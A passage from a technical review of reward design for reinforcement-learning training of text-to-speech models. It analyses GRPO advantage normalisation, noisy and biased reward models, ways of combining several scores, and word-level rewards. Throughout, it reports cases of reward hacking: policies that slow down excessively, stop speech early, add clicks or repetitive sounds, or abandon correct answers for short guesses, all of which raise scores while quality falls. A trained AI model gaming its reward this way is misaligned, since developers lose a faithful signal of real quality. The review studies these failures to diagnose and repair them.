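| DiffRO, regularised reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang, Gao and colleagues read the third row as reward hacking, because emotion improved while naturalness fell below that of supervised fine-tuning. The fall is small relative to the margins of error, so the results show little more than that naturalness failed to improve. They also don't include a count of clicks before and after the repair. The gain in naturalness from 3.61 to 3.81 is clearer, but some of it could come from the 10,000 labelled clips, since the paper doesn't make clear whether the original reward model had also trained on them. Regularisation did improve emotion recognition on recordings from other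 collections, raising accuracy on one Mandarin collection from 64.4% to 81.7%. No experiment trained a separate policy with each of the three techniques, so their individual effects on the speech are unknown.

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* reports a more severe case. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese voice that older people would find easy to follow. Healthcare professionals recorded texts both as they would speak to older adults and in a neutral news style, and a reward model learned to score the first kind higher. The professionals spoke slowly and paused often, so the policy slowed down too, but far too much. Its clips averaged 27.6 seconds, including 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 19.3 and 5.4 seconds for the professionals. In two examples, the reward model scored the generated speech at about 3.5 and 3.7, and the human recording at 2.7.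 Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 rated the policy 2.70 on average, down from 3.55 before GRPO.

The reward already included a pronunciation score, but that did not prevent the problem. Han and colleagues instead repeatedly added the policy's own clips to the reward model's training data, ranking them below the professionals' recordings but above the neutral ones. After the first stage, the clips were close to normal length and the rating was back to 3.54. A second stage with more varied texts raised it to 3.78.

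### Speech that stops early

In Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, the reward involves no outside judge at all. Their method, GOAT, targets skipped words, unwanted repetitions and mispronunciations in CosyVoice 2. On 200 difficult sentences, they found that the error rate tended to be higher when the model was less certain of its next token, with a correlation of about 0.64. They therefore rewarded sequences that the model itself considers probable:

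R(a) = p(a)^(1/T)

where p(a) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in sequence a, and T is a temperature between 0 and 1. GOAT doesn't simply maximise this reward. It trains the policy to generate each sequence with a probability proportional to its reward. At T = 1, that would reproduce the original model, while a lower T shifts probability towards the sequences that were already most likely.

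In some runs, the clips suddenly became much shorter, and the speech broke off before the end of the text. Liu, Fang and colleagues do not analyse why, but the formula may explain it. Every extra token multiplies p(a) by a number below 1, so longer sequences tend to have lower rewards. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a clip cut off after 50 tokens is 2⁷⁵ times as probable as the complete clip of 125, ignoring the probability of stopping there. Lowering T from 1 to 0.825, the value used in the experiments, multiplies this advantage by roughly 60,000. The low probability of stopping early offsets some of the advantage, but perhaps not enough to cancel it.

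The remedy was to train more cautiously, by lowering T gradually from 1 to 0.825 and by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, briefly before lowering it. With a fixed learning rate, the clips were more likely to become shorter. Starting at T = 0.825 led to a worse final error rate but did not make training less stable, so the learning rate seems to matter more for preventing hacking. With both measures, CER on the difficult sentences fell from 8.16% to 6.36% under the system's default sampling. The speech quality evaluation relied on UTMOS and included no listening test.

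Even without the early stops, the model's certainty would be an imperfect reward. Liu, Fang and colleagues found that the model was unusually certain during some repetition errors, and that its certainty had no consistent relation to misplaced pauses.

### Whether a rationale would have helped

These cases don't support the claim that opacity causes bias. CER is easy to trace and GOAT's entire reward fits on one line, yet both biased training. Opaque scores can also be harmless. When Asonitis and colleagues trained a TTS model on DNSMOS or Distill-MOS alone, listeners' preferences stayed within the margin of error of the original model. In the speech enhancement study, however, training on DNSMOS alone lowered the Elo rating from 1476 to 1335. The same score can evidently be safe for one policy and harmful for another, so explaining the score would not be enough to predict the outcome.

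The repairs didn't depend on explanations either. Wang, Gao and colleagues regularised a classifier that still outputs no explanations. Han and colleagues retrained theirs on new examples. The Korean researchers replaced a traceable reward with human choices between two clips, which explain less than a CER does. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Rech and colleagues (2026) responded to the Korean result by adding a score for whether the right words carry emphasis. In comparisons with the same system before GRPO, listeners preferred the new version's emphasis 43.7% of the time and the earlier version's 30.0% of the time.

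A rationale might still have revealed the faults. This table contains invented examples of rationales that accurately explain why a clip got a high reward.

| Case | Account of the high reward | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Korean call-centre voice | "The recogniser found every character, with high confidence." | No, because pitch has no direct part in the reward |
| Emotional speech | "Anger, mainly because of sharp bursts at 0.8 and 2.1 seconds." | Yes |
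| Speech for older adults | "Slow, with long pauses, like the professionals." | Only if someone checks how long the pauses are |
| GOAT | "The tokens were likely, and there were few of them." | Yes, but the length of the clip would too |

In the Korean case, a truthful rationale does not help because it can only describe what the reward measures. A generative reward model that assessed intonation could write "flat intonation", but it could also lower the score, which would give the policy less reason to flatten its speech. The benefit would come from measuring intonation, with or without a written comment.

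Defenders of explained rewards can plausibly reply that a rationale would at least have exposed the faults sooner. Han and colleagues' training run was set to stop only when the average reward had failed to improve for 1,000 steps, so a policy that kept gaining reward by adding pauses would keep training. Repeated references to long pauses in the rationales could have revealed the problem well before the listening test.

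Simple measurements could reveal the same problems more easily. Clip length would have exposed both the long pauses and the early stops, and pitch variation would probably have exposed a monotone voice. Some developers now include such measurements in the reward. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) notes that TTS policies tend to slow down because this helps the recogniser. It penalises clips whose length differs from the group's median and rewards variation in pitch. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) adds reward terms for duration, diversity and the timing of pauses.

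Rationales would be most useful for faults that nobody has thought to measure, such as the clicks in the emotional speech. But the rationale would have to cite the click as the reason for the score. If the reward model scores a click as a sign of anger, its rationale may well be "tense, forceful voice", and a developer who reads that has no reason to stop the training.

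## How unstable scores disturb training

Bias concerns the average of many scores for the same clip. Each single score also varies around that average, and this variation is the simplest form of reward inconsistency. If a reward model scores clip x repeatedly, the k-th score is

sₖ(x) = q(x) + b(x) + εₖ

where q(x) is the listeners' mean rating, b(x) is the bias and εₖ is noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Averaging n independent scores divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias as it was, so the expected squared error is

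b(x)² + σ²/n

With a bias of 0.3 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single score is typically off by 0.5. Averaging 16 scores reduces this error to about 0.32, but averaging more scores cannot reduce it below 0.3.

The formula holds only if the errors are independent. When a reward model always receives two clips in the same order, any effect of the order recurs in every run, so averaging does not remove it. A network that always gives a file the same score can still be inconsistent, because inconsistency also includes giving different scores to equally good clips.

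### Sources of variation

Listeners themselves disagree about how human a conversation sounds. Shen and colleagues collected ratings for 6,579 synthetic conversations, with an average of 6.8 raters each, and for 490 conversations from a different speech model. They randomly split each conversation's raters into two halves and compared the average ratings. The correlation was 0.533 for the first collection and 0.532 for the second. In the first, the two averages typically differed by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

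Shen and colleagues treat these correlations as an upper limit for automatic predictors, but the limit is too low. Each half has only three or four raters, whereas they compare predictors with the average of the whole panel, which is less noisy. If the raters' errors are independent, the whole panel's reliability is 2r/(1 + r) by the Spearman–Brown formula, or about 0.70. A predictor that matched the raters' shared opinion perfectly would then correlate with the panel's average at √0.70, or about 0.83. By the same reasoning, two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.25.

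This disagreement enters the reward model through its training data. To train GSRM, Shen and colleagues rounded each average rating to a whole number, so a conversation averaging 3.4 was labeled 3 and one averaging 3.6 was labeled 4. A different panel could easily have reversed the two labels. Any error the reward model learned from such a label stops changing after training, so it is part of the bias in the model's score for a given clip.

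Ratings from different listening tests are not directly comparable, so Cao and colleagues compared clips only within a collection. Scalar reward models trained on these pairs ranked 80.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.8% for models trained to predict the MOS itself. Part of this lead may be due to the test, which also consisted of pairs.

When a reward model compares two clips, its scores can depend on which clip comes first. *M5-TTS* reports a test for this effect in VoiceJudge, an internal reward model that was trained on about 100,000 human preferences and gives scores without explanations. VoiceJudge scored 311 pairs in both orders, with each pair containing one clip from M5-TTS and one from a rival system. The same system won both times in 288 pairs (92.6%). M5-TTS won 86.5% of pairs when its clip came first and 84.9% when it came second.

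Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because M5-TTS won most pairs in either order. Two judges choosing at random with these win rates would agree on about 75% of pairs. Of the 47 pairs that the rival won in the original order, M5-TTS won 14 after the swap. The two systems also differ clearly in quality, whereas the clips in a GRPO group come from a single policy and should be harder to tell apart. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the order effect, while choosing the order at random, as Cao and colleagues did in their evaluation, only turns it into noise.

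Scores can also lose their meaning on unfamiliar speech, as UTMOS scores did on French speech, converted singing and noisy recordings. Shen and colleagues tested two other predictors of listener ratings, NISQA and UTMOSv2, on their conversations. Both are designed for single utterances, so Shen and colleagues scored each utterance separately and took either the mean or the lowest score.

| Predictor | Correlation with raters, first collection | Second collection |
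|---|---|---|
| NISQA, lowest score | −0.104 | 0.229 |
| NISQA, mean score | −0.174 | 0.164 |
| UTMOSv2, lowest score | −0.161 | 0.245 |
| UTMOSv2, mean score | −0.191 | 0.196 |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics, trained on the first collection | 0.384 | 0.236 |

On the first collection, NISQA and UTMOSv2 tended to score the less human conversations slightly higher. The test was hard for them because the raters judged whole conversations, which averaged 49 seconds. Suitable training data did not fully solve the problem. The predictor based on Audiobox-Aesthetics was trained on ratings of the first collection, but its correlation still fell sharply on the second. Rerunning any of these networks would normally return the same scores, so averaging repeated runs could not help.

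### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

In the earlier GRPO example, four clips scored 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. Scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53 produce the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. Suppose these are the scores the clips deserve, but the reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. This table applies one possible set of errors to both groups.

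| Clip | Error | Score, close group | Advantage | Score, wide group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | +0.06 | 3.56 | +1.13 | 3.06 | −1.26 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 3.49 | −0.85 | 3.18 | −0.64 |
| 3 | +0.03 | 3.55 | +0.85 | 3.43 | +0.64 |
| 4 (best) | −0.05 | 3.48 | −1.13 | 3.55 | +1.26 |

The errors do not change the ranking of the wide group, but in the close group they give the worst clip the highest advantage and the best clip the lowest.

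*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which concerns text models, gives a formula for how often a noisy reward puts an output on the correct side of the group's average:

P = Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 − 1/G)))

Here Δ is the distance between the output's true reward and the group's average, G is the group size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the close group, P is about 64% for clips 1 and 4 and 55% for clips 2 and 3, little better than chance. In the wide group, P is about 99% for clips 2 and 3 and nearly 100% for clips 1 and 4.

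Noise of this kind mostly makes training less efficient. Clip 4 in the close group would still get a positive advantage on average, but it would be about 0.3 instead of 1.34. The rest of each update is random and tends to cancel out over many prompts. A small bias, however, pushes updates in the same direction every time. If the reward model gave slow readings an extra 0.05 points, speed could determine the ranking in close groups while hardly affecting wide ones, and the policy would gradually learn to read more slowly.

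Groups of clips with similar scores are probably common in speech. *GROW* (2026), which trains a TTS model on speaker similarity and word error rate, describes the spread of advantages within a group as small. Reward models are also least accurate on clips of similar quality. When Cao and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in MOS, even the best scalar reward model got at least 40% of the closest pairs wrong. Some of these errors may come from the ratings, since other listeners could have ranked such close pairs the other way.

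### Evidence from image generation

The most direct evidence that magnified score gaps harm training comes from image generation, not speech. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with eight images per group. With the reward model HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

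Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the deterioration of images during training to what they call an illusory advantage. Similar images get nearly equal scores, and dividing the small differences between those scores by a tiny standard deviation produces full-sized advantages. As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's and that images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2. But the two reward models also differ in other ways. A steady drift towards dark images also suggests magnified bias more than magnified noise, because noise would favour dark and bright images equally often.

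Their remedy was to replace the scores with comparisons. A reward model compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, whether they are raw scores or win rates. This weakens the argument by Wang, Li and colleagues that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1. Four clips in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that converting scores to win rates changes nothing in a group of two, because the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

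Win rates can magnify small gaps even further. With scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.90, ordinary GRPO gives the third clip an advantage of −0.52, close to the −0.64 and −0.58 of the two below it. Win rates raise it to +0.45, as if the third clip were clearly better than those two. But win rates also limit the influence of outliers, reducing the top clip's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34. This could help if unusually high scores often come from flaws in the reward model.

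Wang, Li and colleagues also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the reward model. The table shows how well the resulting images matched their prompts on a benchmark the team built to measure this.

| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
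| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 |
| The same, with 10% of the comparisons reversed at random | 67.92 |

Converting the scores to win rates added only 0.7 points, though it visibly reduced the drift towards dark images. Most of the improvement came when a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared images directly, so it is unclear whether the comparisons helped or the reward model was simply better. Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error, since reversing a tenth of the comparisons lowered the result by only about 1.5 points.

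Comparisons also take more computation. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, or 56 if the program presents each pair in both orders. In the image experiments, which used one order, computing rewards took seven seconds per step instead of three for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of five for groups of 16.

### Averaging and rescaling

Scoring each clip several times and averaging the results reduces noise without any change to GRPO. In the close group above, averaging 16 independent scores per clip would lower the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.0125. The chance that a clip lands on the correct side of the group average would rise from 64% to 92% for clips 1 and 4, and from 55% to 68% for clips 2 and 3.

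Most of GSRM's gain from repeated judgments came within the first four, which fits the formula for averaging. Averaging four judgments removes 75% of the noise variance, and adding twelve more removes only another 19%. With 16 judgments, GSRM's correlation with raters on the second collection reached 0.465. Shen and colleagues measured this correlation across different conversations, so it doesn't show how well GSRM ranks several replies to the same prompt.

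Another option is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares. Before noise, the advantages then run from −0.015 to +0.015 in the close group and from −0.3 to +0.3 in the wide one. The close group's ranking is as unreliable as before, but its true differences in quality now have only a twentieth of the influence of those in the wide group.

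*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains when removing the division should help. The variance of the scores in a group is roughly the variance of the true quality plus the variance of the noise. In the example, noise makes up about 95% of the variance in the close group and 5% in the wide one, yet the division gives both groups equally large advantages. In experiments with text models, removing the division improved performance when rewards were noisy and took many different values, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

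However, real but small differences also lose influence. *GROW* keeps the division because, with so little spread, its original weighting mostly reinforced whatever the policy already did. Results from recommendation systems are mixed too. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward was the share of people who had chosen a recommended item. After division, a list that matched one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as a list that matched all 40. One run with this reward diverged, but dividing within each group improved the results in another run, which used a different model and a control on length.

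A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps score differences in closely scored groups small relative to those in widely spread groups. *FlowTTS-GRPO* rescales each reward this way before adding them, so the chosen weights determine how much each one counts. If GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation as usual, it still amplifies small differences within a group. *M5-TTS* rescales speaker similarity and pauses separately within each group. If all eight clips have identical similarity scores, similarity has no effect on the update, but if the scores differ even slightly, it counts in full.

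None of these repairs requires a written explanation, which would add its own sampling noise. GSRM picks each token at random from the most likely candidates that together make up 60% of the probability. For reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues averaged several runs per reply, though they report the number as both 20 and eight. With four replies per prompt, that is 80 or 32 written judgments, whereas UTMOS would need four scores.

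This randomness can be avoided. Cao and colleagues tested their reward models at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the most likely token and so normally writes the same text for the same clips. This makes the score repeatable but not more accurate. Any error in that text becomes part of the bias, and averaging can no longer remove it.

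## Splitting the reward into several scores

Developers can split a reward into separate scores without adding a written rationale. They can score a clip separately on qualities such as wording, voice, prosody and audio quality. *FlowTTS-GRPO*, for example, scores wording, voice and audio quality. Developers can also score each word or moment of the clip separately.

Scoring several aspects of speech separately helps a reward cover more of what listeners care about, while scoring different places in the output separately shows the algorithm which tokens to change. GRPO needs a single advantage for each token, so any aspect scores have to be combined at some point.

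### Sums, gates and separate normalisation

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where rₖ is the score for aspect k and wₖ is its weight. *SwanVoice* averages a pronunciation score and a speaker similarity score with equal weights.

The weights look like a statement of priorities, but GRPO only uses differences within a group, so the influence of a score also depends on how much it varies there. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive this influence for large groups. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between score k and the advantage is

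σₖ / σ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the weighted score and σ is that of the total. Suppose a recogniser score has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.005, while speaker similarity has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.0035 and 0.009, and the correlations with the advantage are 0.36 and 0.93. Similarity largely determines the update despite having less than half the weight.

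A gate makes one score a condition for the others. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* describes a gated reward for a model that plays characters from Chinese television dramas. The style score, mean continuation log-probability (MCLP), comes from an audio language model trained on 3 million hours of transcribed speech. This model receives the text, the generated clip and the text again. A program then computes the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the actor's real recording. If the generated clip has a similar style, the recording is easier to predict and MCLP is higher. The reward is

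R = 0, if CER > 0.2

R = MCLP + 15 − 10 × CER, otherwise

The constant 15 makes the reward positive, since the tested systems had average MCLP values between about −4.6 and −4.9. A clip with an MCLP of −4.7 gets 8.3 if its CER is 20%, but 0 if its CER is 21%. If one clip in a group of eight fails the gate and the others all score about 10.3, the failed clip gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get about +0.38. A difference of 0.1 in MCLP then changes an advantage by only 0.03. Style has a strong influence only in groups where every clip passes, so the policy learns to get the words right before it learns style.

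For clips that pass, the formula is a weighted sum. A rise of one percentage point in CER lowers the reward as much as a drop of 0.1 in MCLP, and 0.1 is slightly more than the policy's average MCLP gain from this training.

The researchers also trained policies on each half of the reward. For the last column of the table, 48 listeners rated how well the speech suited the character and scene, on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

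| Training | CER | MCLP | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.33% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| GRPO on style and CER | 1.13% | −4.636 | 3.58 |
| GRPO on style alone | 61.14% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| GRPO on CER alone | 0.78% | −4.752 | 2.33 |

When trained on style alone, the policy added repetitive sounds to the ends of its utterances, which gave it the best style score but made its speech unintelligible. When trained on CER alone, it spoke more flatly. Training evidently required both scores. It is less clear whether the gate was necessary, because no run replaced it with a plain weighted sum.

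*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* combines its scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score keeps the whole reward low. For scores of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.55 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. The harmonic mean didn't prevent monotone speech, because no way of combining scores can make up for an aspect of speech that none of the scores measures.

Separate normalisation converts each score into an advantage before adding:

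A = Σₖ (rₖ − meanₖ) / standard deviationₖ

Ichihara and colleagues call GRPO with this change MO-GRPO. If the K scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, each score has the same correlation with the total, 1/√K, or about 0.71 for two scores. Changing the units of a score makes no difference.

### One group, two answers

Suppose a policy reads a sentence four times. The accuracy score is 1 if the recogniser finds no mistakes and 0 otherwise. The expression score comes from another model and varies much less.

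| Clip | Accuracy | Expression | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +1 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +1 | +1 − 1 = 0 |

The sums have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Their advantages are exactly the same as those from accuracy alone, so expression has no effect. When accuracy and expression are normalised separately, they cancel, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

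Every rule for combining the scores implies a value judgment about how much extra expression makes up for one wrong word, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The sum favours accuracy because of the units. If the expression model used a scale of 0 to 100, its scores would be 10 and 0, and the sum would favour expression instead. Normalising each score separately removes the effect of the units, but it treats the spread of each score within the group as equally important, even if listeners can't hear a difference of 0.10 in expression.

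Developers can make the choice explicit by adding weights after normalisation. With a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for expression, the accurate clips in the example would get +0.5 and the others −0.5. *M5-TTS* uses these weights for speaker similarity and pauses.

Another option is to limit how far normalisation can magnify a small difference. In its last training stage, *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* adds a fidelity score, which covers wording and voice, to a realism score from a critic. It first divides each score by its standard deviation in the group, with a floor on the divisor of 0.005 for fidelity and 0.3 for realism. If the expression score in the example had a floor of 0.3, its contributions would shrink from ±1 to ±0.17, and the accurate clips would get the higher total. Choosing a floor also means judging which differences are too small to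 matter. The floor only controls the balance between the scores. GRPO then normalises their sum, which can magnify small differences again.

The evidence for MO-GRPO comes from text and from a simulated choice among 50 options, not from speech. In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to translate English into readable Japanese. They used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability scores varied more. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, partly by producing English text, which contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini rated these translations better than the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

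A similar experiment with Chinese suggests that the combination rule was only part of the problem. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the readability score for text in the wrong language. With the penalty, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, and its win rate against the original model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74.0%. Fixing the faulty score therefore helped about as much as changing the rule. No human readers judged the translations. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weighting can be a poor choice if some goals matter more or some reward models are less reliable.

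### Training only on unanimous verdicts

Developers can avoid choosing weights altogether if they use only pairs of clips on which all the scores agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, did this for models that repair noisy, distorted or echoing recordings. A pair enters the training data only if one clip beats the other on four measures:

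- NISQA for perceived quality
- DNSMOS for the clarity of the signal
- SpeechBERTScore, which compares the content with that of the clean recording
- speaker similarity for the voice

The resulting collection has about 80,000 pairs, which Zhang and colleagues used for DPO.

In the example with four clips, accuracy and expression disagree whenever two clips differ, so this method would produce no pairs. It doesn't settle how to weigh one quality against another, because it discards the pairs where they conflict. It also discards a lot of data. If four measures were unrelated, they would agree on only one pair in eight. The method also keeps pairs where the winner leads by only a tiny margin on every measure.

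Zhang and colleagues tested whether agreement protects against reward hacking by training the same autoregressive model on pairs chosen by one measure at a time. Higher values are better in every column.

| Pairs chosen by | DNSMOS overall | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All four measures | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
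| DNSMOS overall | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |

Training on all four measures gave the best result on every measure except SpeechBERTScore, where it was 0.001 behind. It raised NISQA more than training on NISQA alone did. Perhaps a clip that scores higher on four imperfect measures is more likely to be better than one that scores higher on a single measure. But training on a single measure did little harm to the others. The largest loss was 0.009 points of DNSMOS, so the table is clearer evidence that combining measures helps than that training on one leads to reward hacking.

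Training on unanimous pairs also doesn't guarantee that every score will improve. On a set of singing recordings, speaker similarity fell slightly for all three types of model that Zhang and colleagues trained, in one case from 0.915 to 0.909, even though every winning clip in the training data had higher speaker similarity than the losing clip.

Listeners preferred the DPO-trained models in 36.4% to 54.5% of comparisons and the original models in 9.1% to 24.2%, and the rest were ties. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/33, so each test may have included as few as 33 judgments. Listeners did not compare models trained on four measures with models trained on one. Restoration is also an easier case than text-to-speech, because the prosody is already in the recording.

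### When the combination itself causes the failure

An extra score can make training worse even if it measures something useful. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) reports a mild example from speech recognition. A recogniser trained with GRPO on WER alone had a WER of 16.77%. Adding CER to the reward raised it to 18.27%, and adding a penalty for transcripts of the wrong length raised it to 17.42%. Since WER was also the measure of success, the extra terms could only help indirectly. Extra scores would be more useful for training a speech generator, because listeners care about qualities that WER doesn't measure.

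*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more serious failure, in which the total reward rises while performance on the main task collapses. By the paper's definition, multi-reward hacking occurs if every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy that does not maximise it. Each score may be legitimate on its own, so the fault can lie entirely in how they are combined.

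Their model has a primary reward, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary one, such as a short answer. Each is either 0 or 1. One strategy is to guess briefly, which always earns the reward for brevity and is sometimes correct. The other is to work the problem out, which is usually correct but seldom short. Let η be the chance that an answer earns both rewards, the same for both strategies, and let ρ be the chance that careful work still gives a correct answer when it doesn't earn both. If f is the combined reward, guessing leads by

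(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(one reward) − f(no reward)]

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing is correct 10% of the time and always short, so its rewards add up to 1.1 on average. Careful work is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01, so the sum favours guessing.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO moves the policy entirely to guessing, whatever the starting point, under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. They assume that each update equals its expected value. In a simulation that began with 45% careful work and 5% guesses, the policy first favoured careful work and then switched to guessing.

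A small weight on brevity may not prevent this. On a hard problem, all four answers in a group may be wrong. If one of them is short and brevity has a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as with a weight of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight.

The proposed defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives credit for the auxiliary rewards only if the answer earns a chosen anchor reward:

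R = R_anchor × (1 + Σ λₖRₖ) / (1 + Σ λₖ)

where Rₖ are the auxiliary rewards and λₖ their weights. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, an answer that is only short gets 0, one that is only correct gets 0.5, and one that is both gets 1.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then select the reward whose copy has drifted least from the original, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the policy towards behaviour the original model almost never showed. This procedure selected correctness in all their tests.

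All the experiments used text, either mathematics problems or computer programs. The table gives results for the language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. The middle column is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
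| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Credit only for answers with both | 21.9% | 9 |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 |

Separate normalisation failed here, although it had worked in translation. The proof doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but the experiment fits Ichihara and colleagues' warning about goals of unequal importance. A gate that required both rewards also failed, probably because it gave full credit to a lucky guess and none to a long, correct solution. TAG avoided the collapse by also rewarding long correct answers.

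The gate for role-play speech follows a similar principle, since speech gets no reward for style if too many words are wrong. But TAG would be harder to apply to speech in general. A program can check the primary goal in mathematics, but the primary goal in speech is usually a listener's approval, which a reward model can only estimate. The test for choosing the anchor could also mislead developers. A CER reward that was already perfect for every clip would produce no advantages and therefore no drift, so it would become the anchor without having improved the policy. Li and colleagues caution that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

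Combining scores can still work in speech, as it did for Asonitis and colleagues. The results from text show that whether it works depends on which scores are added and how easily the policy can earn each one.

### Scores for individual words

Aspect scores usually yield one advantage for the whole clip, however developers combine them, as with GSRM's averaged ratings. Splitting the reward by position in the clip can give each part its own training signal. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents W3AR, which rewards each word separately and needs neither human ratings nor written reasons.

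W3AR uses Whisper, a speech recogniser whose decoder produces text while attending to the audio. For each piece of text, the attention weights show which moments of the audio the decoder relies on. W3AR gives the decoder the correct text and examines the weights instead of the transcript. It computes two scores:

purity = total attention weight in a window of six frames around the peak

monotonicity = tanh(0.1 × (position of this peak − position of the previous peak))

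Purity is high if the attention is concentrated on one short stretch of audio, which suggests a clearly spoken word. Monotonicity is positive if the attention peak moves forward in time, zero if it stays in place and negative if it moves back, as it might when the policy stutters or repeats a word. The reward for a word is the average of the two scores. The word's advantage is this reward minus the average for the same word across a group of eight clips. Like Dr. GRPO, W3AR doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

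The update then becomes

Σₙ Σₜ A(n, w(t)) ∇ log π(aₜ)

where n is the clip, aₜ is its t-th speech token and w(t) is the word that the token belongs to. In basic GRPO, A would depend only on n.

Suppose two clips of the same three words get these rewards:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Clip B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Word-level advantage for clip A | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | |
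| Word-level advantage for clip B | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | |

With the averages as rewards, both clips would have an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. Separate word rewards move the policy toward the good version of each word and away from the bad one. This comparison works because both clips contain the same text. Replies in a spoken dialogue may use different words, leaving no matching words to compare.

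Wang and Sun applied W3AR to the TTS system CosyVoice and tested it on voices from a collection CosyVoice had been trained on and from two other collections. Twenty native English speakers rated the clips for naturalness.

| Voices | WER before | WER after | Naturalness before | Naturalness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
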